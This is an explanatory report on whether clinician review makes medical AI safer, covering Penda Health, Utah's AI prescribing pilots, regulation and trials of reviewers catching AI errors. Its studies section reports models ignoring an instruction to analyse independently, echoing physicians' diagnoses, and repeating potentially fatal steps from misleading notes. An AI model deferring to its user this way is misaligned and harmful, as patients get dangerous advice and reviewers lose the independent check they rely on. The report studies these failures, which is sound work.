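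Penda's managers then began to promote the tool. They coached clinicians individually, appointed enthusiastic colleagues to help others, and told clinicians how often they left red warnings unresolved compared with their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved red warning fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. The reduction in errors compared with clinicians who didn't have the tool also grew for three of the four types:

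| Type of error | First month | After active promotion |
|---|---|---|
| **History and examination** | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| **Choice of tests** | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| **Diagnosis** | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| **Treatment** | 4.3% | 12.7% |

The first-month reductions for diagnosis and treatment could be due to chance. Penda also made the software faster during that month, so the promotion may not explain all of the later improvement. But clinicians had made the final decisions from the start, and that alone had not persuaded them to act on the warnings.

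Many errors remained even with the tool. Korom and colleagues' figures imply that the raters found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. The raters often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error, so these percentages are uncertain. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

All 36 clinicians with the tool who answered a survey said it had improved their care, though 21 others didn't answer. Their complaints resembled those from the interviews with American clinicians. Several wanted the tool to follow Kenyan guidelines more closely, and one said it "keeps on changing the approach of management". The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it.

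*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a randomised trial that began at the same clinics days after this study ended and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had AI Consult and 2.0% of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinicians and clinics, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although the raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool. One of the researchers told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

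Experts also reviewed 1,000 red warnings from the trial. They rated 91.8% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. Since the experts rated only 82 warnings as neutral or worse, at least 150 of the 232 that clinicians rejected outright were among those rated mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The experts considered the clinician's response unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

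Clinicians therefore did not always follow the tool's advice, even when it was sound and they thought well of the tool. The trial offered no incentives to follow the advice, which may be part of the reason. A busy clinician might also agree with a warning but lack the time to act on it, or the patient might already have left for the pharmacy. One Penda clinician told Michigan Public that the advice was seldom wrong and that she found it helpful about half the time, which suggests that some correct advice was not worth acting on.

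Patients, who never saw AI Consult's interface, were equally satisfied with and without it. This suggests that clinicians can use a language model without making patients less satisfied, but it doesn't show how patients would feel about advice they knew came from AI.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah plans to let AI renew some prescriptions with no clinician involved, through a service run by the start-up Doctronic. Patients verify their identity, select a drug a clinician has already prescribed, and answer questions about side effects and changes in their health. The AI can't start a new treatment or change a dose. State and federal law don't ordinarily allow AI to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

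Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that at launch the service covered 190 common drugs and excluded painkillers, ADHD drugs and injections. Each renewal cost $4. Physicians were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. The AI would then handle that class itself and pass uncertain cases to a physician. This plan is close to what the validation argument supports.

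However, 250 cases can reveal only fairly common errors. Even if physicians found no errors in any of them, the true error rate could be as high as about 1.2%, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval (approximately 3 divided by the number of cases). An error rate of 1% might be tolerable for a skin cream but not for a drug that can cause serious bleeding.

Physicians have not in fact agreed with every renewal. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the state's results for the first five months as percentages. Applied to 1,000 requests, they come to roughly:

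| | Physician agreed with the AI | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| **AI recommended renewal (720)** | 655 | 65 |
| **AI passed the case to a physician (280)** | 193 | 87 |

For the 65, the physician wanted more information before renewing, such as a laboratory result. Without the check, those patients would have received their drugs straight away. Most might have come to no harm, but the figures can't show how many. For the 87, the physician thought the AI had been too cautious, which causes delay but is otherwise safe.

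The agreement rate is also limited as a test of the AI because physicians based their judgement on information it had gathered, so they would probably miss a symptom it had failed to ask about. Automation bias could have made them more willing to agree. Doctronic told regulators that its system had matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases, a much higher rate. However, that was a different task, and the company did the review itself.

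In October 2026, a physician still had to approve every renewal that the AI recommended in Utah's prescription pilot, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). News reports have often described the pilot as if this check had already been removed. Constantin (2026), for example, says in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* that the state let AI renew prescriptions "without a doctor". Because the pilot has so far tested AI only with a human check, it can't show whether patients would accept renewals without one.

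Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state in April to suspend the pilot. It complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and argued that each renewal requires a fresh clinical decision about doses, side effects and interactions. A physician quoted in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* gives the example of a patient who mentions a headache or a rash while asking for more tablets. The clinician must then work out whether the drug is the cause.

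The state kept the pilot but removed two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). In October it also approved three more clinical pilots, including one from August AI that covers renewals and one from Expect Fitness that drafts exercise plans for pelvic-floor problems. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that professionals will at first review both kinds of output. HealthDay adds that the two companies need regulators' written approval before they reduce this oversight.

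The remaining pilot, from Nolla Health, lets AI choose a first prescription for acne from eight creams and gels. A physician reviews the prescriptions for the first 100 patients before the AI sends them. For the next 400 patients, a physician reviews the prescriptions weekly, after the AI has sent them. From then on, a physician checks at least 10% of prescriptions once a month.

Only the first stage is a human check before treatment. Suppose that in the last stage the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and 10 are wrong. A 10% sample would include about one of the wrong prescriptions, and that patient might already have used the cream for weeks. Checking a sample can show whether the system is getting worse, but it protects few individual patients. That may be reasonable here, since the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling.

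Nolla charges about $5 a month for its app, while a visit to a dermatologist usually costs $150 to $300. In Pew's survey, most people who were open to AI ordering refills wanted a final human review, but Pew didn't mention money in the question. Some of them might give up the review to save $150.

Responsibility is less clear in Utah than for eye screening. Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds its AI to the same standard as a physician. But according to TechTarget, the health-law scholar Michelle Mello considers the contract unclear about the company's accountability if an error injures a patient. Each Nolla prescription carries a clinician's name even though no clinician writes it. A patient might wrongly assume that the clinician reviewed the prescription, and the clinician could be held responsible for a decision the software made.

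### How the law encourages a human check

American law gives developers a reason to keep a clinician between their software and the patient. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 created an exemption from device rules for software whose basis a clinician can independently review. This condition, as quoted in the FDA guidance, is meant to ensure that the clinician does not "rely primarily" on the software. A program that advises patients directly can't use the exemption. The eye-screening system can't use it either, so its manufacturer needed FDA authorisation.

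The exemption depends on what the software is designed to let clinicians do. A developer can meet the condition by explaining the basis of each recommendation well, without showing that clinicians read the explanation. If doctors approved every recommendation without looking, that alone would not make the software a medical device. The law therefore encourages companies to include a clinician but does little to ensure that the clinician reviews the recommendations.

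The FDA's January 2026 guidance also reduced what the clinician has to contribute. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports criticism of the agency's 2022 guidance, which generally treated software that gave one specific recommendation as a device. According to Hooper Lundy, the agency now says it won't enforce device rules on otherwise exempt software that gives one recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. The doctor then only has to agree with a recommendation instead of choosing from a list, which probably makes careless approval easier, although listing poor alternatives just to satisfy a rule wouldn't help anyone.

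The exemption is doubtful for sepsis alerts because the FDA counts urgency against the software. The agency also considers how automated the software is, according to the National Law Review. The clinicians who used TREWS didn't rely on explanations anyway. They checked the alert by examining the patient, a check that the FDA's condition about reviewing the software's basis doesn't cover.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices, so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. The article doesn't generally require a clinician to approve each output before it takes effect. A hospital might therefore comply by supervising a system as a whole, which many patients would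 not regard as a human check.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Until then, European hospitals that require a clinician's approval do so because of other laws or their own policies.

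California law gives clinics an incentive to have a person review AI-generated messages to patients. Under Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, a clinic that uses generative AI to write to patients about their clinical information must disclose this and tell them how to reach a person. Messages that a licensed or certified healthcare provider has read and reviewed are exempt.

This exemption assumes that patients no longer need to know about the AI once a professional has checked its work. Many patients would probably disagree, since most adults in Pew's survey wanted providers to tell them about any AI used in their care. Clinics also have a reason to avoid the notice, because mentioning AI lowered people's ratings of doctors and their advice in several experiments. A clinic could have a provider skim each message and send it without mentioning AI. The patient couldn't tell whether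 the review was careful, and wouldn't know to ask.

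## Trials of whether the human check catches errors

A human check protects a patient only if the reviewer rejects wrong advice and leaves right advice alone. Records from ordinary care rarely show whether this happens, because nobody knows at the time which advice is wrong. Experts did judge the advice afterwards at Penda Health, but there the AI was checking the clinicians rather than the reverse. Researchers can test reviewers directly by giving them recommendations that the researchers already know to be right or wrong.

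### Wrong advice that reviewers accepted

*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) describes a pilot study of whether clinicians catch errors in AI recommendations. The 59 nurses and nine physicians each read 21 short descriptions of imaginary patients with common complaints, each with a diagnosis and recommendation from a language model. Ten of the recommendations were correct and 11 were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation, then immediately learned whether the AI had been right and gained or lost points accordingly.

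| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong recommendations (748)** | 374 (50%) | 374 (50%) |
| **Correct recommendations (680)** | 568 (84%) | 112 (16%) |

In fifty of the "rejections", the participant ran out of time. When those are excluded, participants accepted 52% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 13% of the correct ones.

Checking improved accuracy somewhat in this trial. Participants made the right choice 66% of the time, compared with 48% if they had accepted every recommendation and 52% if they had rejected every one. But they had good reason to be suspicious, because the AI was wrong in more than half of the cases and they saw this as they went along. Clinicians who review AI advice at work seldom find out so quickly that they have approved a mistake. The first four recommendations were all correct, which may have built some trust that remained after later errors.

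Participants trusted wrong recommendations about 0.8 points less than correct ones on a seven-point scale, even before they learned which were wrong. Some may have felt uneasy about a recommendation and accepted it anyway. A hospital therefore can't assume that its reviewers reject bad advice just because a survey shows that they distrust it.

The 50% shows how often the check failed in the pilot, but it doesn't measure automation bias because no group worked without AI. Some nurses might have made the same wrong diagnosis unaided, especially since diagnosis isn't usually a nurse's job. To isolate automation bias, researchers would have to give some reviewers wrong AI advice and others no advice on the same cases, then compare their mistakes.

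Other experiments suggest that some of the failures do come from the advice. Choudhury and colleagues note that in the chest X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues, inaccurate advice made physicians' diagnoses less accurate, and some radiologists repeatedly followed wrong advice. They also describe a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues in which 223 dermatologists relied much more on their own judgement, and followed correct advice more than incorrect advice. The dermatologists were specialists classifying the kind of image they see every day, so a reviewer's expertise in the particular problem may matter a great deal, though the radiologists were specialists too.

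Time pressure made no visible difference. Half of the participants had 45 seconds for each case and accepted 50.5% of the wrong recommendations, while the others had no limit and accepted 49.5%. However, the two groups also saw different cases, and the descriptions were short enough to read in well under a minute, whereas a real record can run to hundreds of pages.

The pilot also used only errors that were visible in the text. If the plan for the woman with atrial fibrillation left out the kidney test, her doctor would have no wrong sentence to object to. Reviewers probably catch omissions less often than they caught the errors in the pilot.

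These figures are a rough guide at best. The participants came from a paid online panel, and nobody verified that they were nurses or physicians. GPT-4 drafted the cases from a 2010 textbook, and one physician approved them.

### Whether the doctor or the AI goes first

Patients had more trust in doctors who reached a diagnosis before looking at the AI's suggestion. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested whether this order also makes doctors more accurate. They randomly assigned 70 US physicians to one of two workflows that used a version of GPT-4 customised for the trial.

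In the AI-first group, the physicians gave the AI the case first and used its answer while writing their own. In the AI-second group, they wrote their answers using ordinary resources such as Google and UpToDate, pasted them into the AI along with the case, and then decided whether to revise them. The AI also compared the physicians' diagnoses with its own and commented on both. The cases came from real patients. Without knowing who had written each answer, graders scored its diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

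| | Average score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| **Physicians without AI** | 75% | not given |
| **AI second** | 82% | 11.5 minutes |
| **AI first** | 85% | 10.5 minutes |
| **AI alone** | 87% | not applicable |

(The score for AI alone is 90% in the paper's summary and 87% in its results. The score for physicians without AI comes from the first answers of the AI-second group.)

Physicians using either workflow clearly did better than physicians without AI. The three-point gap between the workflows could easily be due to chance, and so could the difference in time. The time difference grew to about a minute and a half when the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions. The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient, and that gap is less likely to be due to chance.

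The order that patients find reassuring did not make doctors more accurate in this trial, and may have made them slightly less accurate. This may be because the AI was so good at these cases. It scored 87% and the doctors scored 75%, so a doctor who simply copied the AI would do well. This supports using the AI but gives little support to the human check, because the doctors who worked with the AI did no better than the AI alone. That comparison rests on only 30 AI answers, so the doctors may have added a small benefit that the trial was too small to detect.

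The trial did not measure how often physicians accepted wrong advice or rejected right advice. The closest figure comes from the AI-second group, where the researchers could compare each physician's answers before and after seeing the AI's opinion. The score for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. Nearly all the decreases were of one point out of four. They show that a doctor's answer can get worse after seeing the AI's opinion, but not whether the AI's advice was wrong or the doctor misapplied it in each case.

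All 14 physicians in the AI-second group who never asked the AI a follow-up question changed their answers after reading its opinion. The AI may have made good points, or the physicians may have deferred to it with little resistance. The trial can't show which, and a patient told only that a doctor had reviewed the result couldn't tell either.

### How the doctor's opinion changes the AI's

Everett and colleagues told the AI to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers, but it apparently didn't. In a sample of 58 cases, they counted how often the AI's list of diagnoses included all three that a physician had proposed. This happened in 3% of cases when the AI had not seen the physician's answers and in 48% when it had. For the recommended next steps, the figures were 24% and 52%.

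A doctor who asks an AI for a second opinion in this way may get her own first opinion back. The agreement looks like independent confirmation, and the explanation can make it seem that the AI reached the answer on its own.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, studied this effect in more detail with 61 difficult published cases. They tested eight models, most at several levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 21 versions. Each version analysed a case without notes, then with notes from an imaginary expert whose list included the correct diagnosis, and then with notes from a clinician whose list left it out.

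Every version of the AI included the correct diagnosis in its own list more often when given the expert's notes, with an average gain of 20.4 percentage points. The misleading notes lowered the rate by an average of 5.4 points. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, the oldest kind of model in the comparison, and almost zero for Gemini 3 Pro. More reasoning effort made GPT-5 harder to mislead but had no consistent effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

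The gain from expert notes may come partly from copying. An AI system that repeated the expert's list word for word would include the correct diagnosis but teach the expert nothing. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that they can't easily separate copying from better reasoning.

The misleading notes also recommended next steps that could harm the patient. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the steps that physicians rated as potentially fatal. Gemini 3 Pro, at its higher reasoning setting, repeated 11%, but its suggestions hardly moved towards the clinician's, so it would probably have proposed most of those steps even if the notes hadn't recommended them. In longer exchanges, where the clinician argued with the AI, some models readily changed their answers and others almost never did. Bad arguments could still change the answers of models that otherwise rarely changed them.

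Everett and colleagues' trial used a model from the GPT-4 family, which may have agreed with physicians more readily than a model a hospital would buy today. The results for newer models in the second study suggest that developers can reduce this tendency a lot, but not that they have eliminated it.

The AI's answer can also influence the doctor. A doctor who reads it first may settle on it, which Everett and colleagues suspect happened in their AI-first group. When either influences the other, the case no longer gets the two independent judgments that a check depends on.

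An invented example shows how much this can cost. A doctor has to choose between two diagnoses and is right 80% of the time. An AI system is right 85% of the time, and its mistakes have nothing to do with the doctor's. They agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

Both right: 0.80 × 0.85 = 68%

Both wrong: 0.20 × 0.15 = 3%

They agree in 71% of cases, and when they do, they are right 96% of the time (68 ÷ 71). They disagree in the other 29%, and somebody should look at those cases again.

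Now suppose that in half of the cases, picked at random, the AI just repeats the doctor's answer. They agree more often, in 85.5% of cases, but their agreement is less informative because they are right in only 87% of those cases. The share of all cases in which the AI's answer exposes a mistake by the doctor falls from 17% to 8.5%. The same thing happens if the doctor copies the AI, except that the AI's mistakes go unnoticed.

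For this reason, a hospital can't judge how well its human check works by how often clinicians agree with the AI. The same caution applies to the agreement rate in Utah's prescription pilot.

### Holding back advice until a physician approves it

Google has tested a design that comes close to the human check most people seem to have in mind. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, called g-AMIE (guardrailed Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer). It asks the patient about symptoms and medical history in a text chat, but isn't supposed to give any diagnosis or advice meant for that patient. A separate part of the software checks every reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain such advice.

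After the chat, g-AMIE writes a medical note and drafts a message telling the patient the likely diagnosis and what to do next. A physician sees the note, the draft and the full transcript on one screen, and can edit any of the AI's text. Before anything is sent to the patient, the physician must either approve the message or arrange to speak to them.

The researchers tested this with actors playing patients in 60 scenarios. They ran each scenario three times, once with g-AMIE, once with a doctor who had at most about five years' experience, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. All three had to follow the same rule about withholding advice. Experienced physicians then reviewed the notes and messages without knowing who had produced them, and other physicians rated the results.

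g-AMIE kept to the rule in 90% of consultations, about the same as the nurse practitioners and physician assistants (91.7%) and better than the doctors (71.7%). It also asked about more of the warning signs that the examiners considered important, though it still covered only 64% of them. A reviewer who works from the transcript can notice that the AI never asked about chest pain, but can't know what the patient would have answered.

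The reviewing physicians approved g-AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of cases. That figure can't show whether the check worked, because most of the drafts may have deserved approval. The effect of the edits is more revealing. According to the raters, the edits changed the quality of g-AMIE's diagnoses as follows:

| | Number of cases (of 60) |
|---|---|
| **Edits improved the diagnoses** | 4 |
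| **No change** | 43 |
| **Edits made the diagnoses worse** | 13 |

The same reviewers did better with drafts written by people, improving the diagnoses in 12 of the doctors' cases and 10 of those from the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. These drafts were weaker to begin with, which left more to correct. Some of the damage to g-AMIE's notes may also have been slight. Reviewers often shortened them by cutting the reasons for a diagnosis, and a rater might give a note a lower score for that without thinking the patient was worse off.

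Even so, the review was far from thorough. The raters considered the final decision appropriate in only half of g-AMIE's cases, and in most cases thought the reviewer had not made the edits the note needed. g-AMIE's cases still did better on this measure than those of both groups of clinicians. Patients in this study would have benefited mostly from the AI's good drafting, since the physician's review would have made someone responsible for the advice but done little to improve its accuracy.

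Doctors reviewed a case in about 60% of the time that a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. If a consultation takes 20 minutes, the review takes about 12. This would save doctors some time, but much less than glancing at each draft would, and a clinic short of doctors will be under pressure to shorten the reviews. The reviews in the study did not correct much even at their full length, and two-minute reviews seem unlikely to correct more.

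These results also bear on a much more common use of AI, drafting replies to patients' messages. Like g-AMIE's reviewers, a clinician who reviews such a draft has to read fluent text, compare it with the record and decide whether to send it. The errors most likely to get through are probably a missing warning or a fact that the record doesn't support. g-AMIE's reviewers caught some errors of both kinds, adding advice to seek more urgent care and removing invented details. But unlike a clinician clearing an inbox at the end of a shift, they had been told to act as if they were responsible for the outcome, and they knew that researchers would examine their work.

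### Supervision with real patients

Actors follow a script, so researchers later tried a related version of AMIE with real patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports on 100 adults who chatted with the system up to five days before an urgent care appointment at a Boston clinic. Google developed the AI and took part in both studies.

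Unlike g-AMIE, this AI told patients about possible diagnoses during the chat, without waiting for a doctor's approval. A physician watched each conversation live by video link and could stop it if the patient was distressed or the AI might cause harm. Afterwards, the physician corrected any errors with the patient. The clinic then sent the transcript and a summary to the doctor the patient was due to see.

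Supervisors did not have to stop any of the 100 conversations, but they commented three times: to rule out an emergency, to explain when the patient should seek urgent help, and to correct the AI when it placed a past operation in the future. With a sample this small, the true rate of conversations that need stopping could still be as high as about 3%. The patients were also at fairly low risk, because the clinic had already screened out emergencies and the researchers had excluded pregnancy and mental health problems.

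Live supervision is a strong check, but it occupies a physician for the whole conversation, and often beforehand while the patient gets the video link working. It makes sense for a first trial, but not as a way to save doctors' time.

The doctors' own review before appointments was less reliable. In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned (27%), the doctors who saw the patients said they had not had a chance to read the transcript or summary beforehand. They returned no survey for the remaining patients, and may have read even fewer of those transcripts. Staff had to transfer the files securely and email them, so better software might solve much of the problem. But this happened in a closely watched study, with doctors who had volunteered for it.

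The AI's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90% of cases, and its top choice was right in 56%. Raters who didn't know which diagnoses were the AI's judged them about as good as the doctors'. But most of the doctors had read the AI's list before writing their own, so the similar ratings are weaker evidence of equal ability than they seem. The doctors had not seen the AI's plans, and their own were more practical and cost-effective. Doctors know which tests their clinic can run and which specialist has a free appointment, so a reviewer can make a plan more practical and cost-effective even when the AI's medical reasoning is sound.

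### Whether patients could check the advice themselves

Doctors miss many errors, but patients don't seem able to check a diagnosis themselves instead. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), an early version of a study in the journal *NEJM AI*, compared people's ratings of doctors' answers to medical questions with their ratings of high- and low-accuracy AI answers. Participants did not know where each answer came from.

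Participants rated the inaccurate AI answers about as highly as the doctors' answers for validity, trustworthiness and completeness. The inaccurate answers scored slightly higher on average, though this could be due to chance. Participants were also willing to act on these answers, and could not tell good advice from bad using only the text.

This is compatible with the experiments in which people trusted advice less when a label mentioned AI. A label makes people warier of all AI advice, right or wrong, but it doesn't help them identify the wrong advice, which a check requires. A patient who distrusts everything a chatbot writes will avoid its mistakes but also lose its good advice.

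Lopez and colleagues cite evidence that language models may fail to help members of the public identify a condition or decide where to seek care, even when the same models do well without a human user.

Patients can still check part of the work. Both versions of AMIE summarise what the patient has told them and ask whether the summary is correct. The woman with atrial fibrillation may not be able to judge a dose, but she knows whether she has had a fall or already takes aspirin. She can catch wrong facts that go into the advice, which leaves the doctor more time to check the conclusion, and with the stroke score she can check the conclusion too.

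### What the measured rates imply

The earlier model of when a human check is worthwhile used invented figures for the reviewer, who caught 50% of errors and overrode 1% of correct advice. In Choudhury and colleagues' pilot, participants also caught 50% of errors, but they rejected 16.5% of correct advice. The calculation below uses the pilot's figures and keeps the model's other assumptions: the AI is wrong for 10% of patients, following wrong advice does 100 units of harm, overriding correct advice does 50, and each review counts as 1 unit.

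| | Invented reviewer | Reviewers in the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm prevented** | 0.10 × 0.5 × 100 = 5 | 0.10 × 0.5 × 100 = 5 |
| **Harm from wrong overrides** | 0.90 × 0.01 × 50 = 0.45 | 0.90 × 0.165 × 50 = 7.4 |
| **Cost of review** | 1 | 1 |
| **Net result of checking** | +3.55 | −3.4 |

At the measured rates, the check does more harm than good, more because reviewers reject good advice than because they miss errors. Nine in ten recommendations are correct, so even a modest rate of wrong rejections adds up. The check would do more good than harm only if the AI were wrong for more than about 16% of patients, or about 14% if the 50 decisions that ran out of time are excluded.

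Higher stakes can make the human check worthwhile. At an error rate of 10%, the same reviewers would be worth having if wrong advice did more than about 170 units of harm instead of 100. A hospital could therefore be right to have them review anticoagulant doses but not skin creams.

There are good reasons not to take the result literally. The participants had learned that the AI was wrong more than half the time. Reviewers of a better system would presumably reject less of its good advice, but they would probably also catch fewer of its errors because they would be used to approving its advice. The model may also greatly overstate the harm of rejecting a correct recommendation, since in a real clinic the doctor may just order another test. On the other hand, it treats every reviewer who rejects wrong advice as then getting the answer right, and participants in the pilot weren't asked for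 a better answer.

The g-AMIE study allows a second rough estimate, for physicians with far more training in diagnosis. Their edits improved the diagnoses in 4 of 60 cases and made them worse in 13. Assuming the same burden of review, the edits would be worthwhile only if a worsened diagnosis did at most about a quarter as much harm as an uncorrected one. That may well be true, since some of the edits were minor. But the estimate covers only diagnoses and leaves out the four cases in which the physician declined to send the AI's message.

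Both estimates suggest that reviewing every output could leave patients no safer, and perhaps less safe, when the AI is accurate and the reviewer sees only the AI's text. They don't justify removing the reviewer when the AI's error rate is unknown.

### Designs that make review more than a formality

The simplest improvement is to have the doctor and the AI each record a diagnosis before seeing the other's. The software has to withhold the doctor's diagnosis from the AI, because Everett and colleagues found that telling the AI to ignore it isn't enough. The doctor then has to resolve any difference between the two answers. This takes longer, and the trial provides no evidence that it raises average scores, so hospitals might reserve it for decisions where an unnoticed error would be serious.

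In the three models they tried, Lopez and colleagues found that explicitly stating the clinician's uncertainty in the request restored the accuracy lost to misleading notes and kept the benefit of expert notes. They also ran each case 20 times and kept only the next steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. This cut the share of potentially fatal suggestions that the models repeated from 32% to 5% on average. Repeating the runs protects against suggestions the AI makes only occasionally, but not against a mistake it makes every time.

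A reviewer also needs information that the AI didn't have. Clinicians who used the TREWS sepsis alert could examine the patient, and the Boston doctors knew what their own clinic could offer. g-AMIE's reviewers had only a transcript, and their review made the diagnoses worse overall. Calling the patient might help a reviewer more than spending another five minutes on the AI's note.

Hospitals can also send reviewers fewer, better-chosen cases. Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026), in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, propose a system in which fixed clinical rules come first, cheap AI models screen the output, stronger models examine anything doubtful, and people see only the risky cases that remain unresolved. They warn that a screen with too many false alarms would overload the reviewers. They have not tested this framework in a trial, and two of them work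 for a company in the field.

The model shows why the idea is attractive. Suppose that an AI system writes 1,000 plans and 100 of them are wrong. A screen picks out 200 plans, and 80 of the wrong ones are among them. (These figures are invented, and describe a good screen.) Reviewers with the pilot's rates then see plans that are wrong 40% of the time:

Review all 1,000 plans: 1,000 × −3.4 = −3,400

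Review only the 200: 200 × (20 − 4.9 − 1) = +2,820

The same reviewers go from causing harm on balance to preventing it, because they see less good advice that they could wrongly reject. However, 20 wrong plans reach patients with no human check. Some patients would object to that even if they understood the calculation, and a clinic would have to tell them that a doctor reviews only some plans.

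A rule-based program can do part of the screening by checking every AI-generated dose against the patient's kidney results and allergies. Fatigue and good prose don't affect it. But it can catch only the errors that someone thought to write a rule for, so the clinician still has to make the open-ended decisions.

A hospital can test whether its reviewers catch errors, whatever review design it uses, by mixing plans with deliberate mistakes into their ordinary workload. It could block these plans from reaching any patient and count how many the reviewers reject. It would also have to count the good plans they reject, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error. If reviewers caught half of 100 planted errors, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points, which is precise enough to distinguish them from a team that catches three-quarters.
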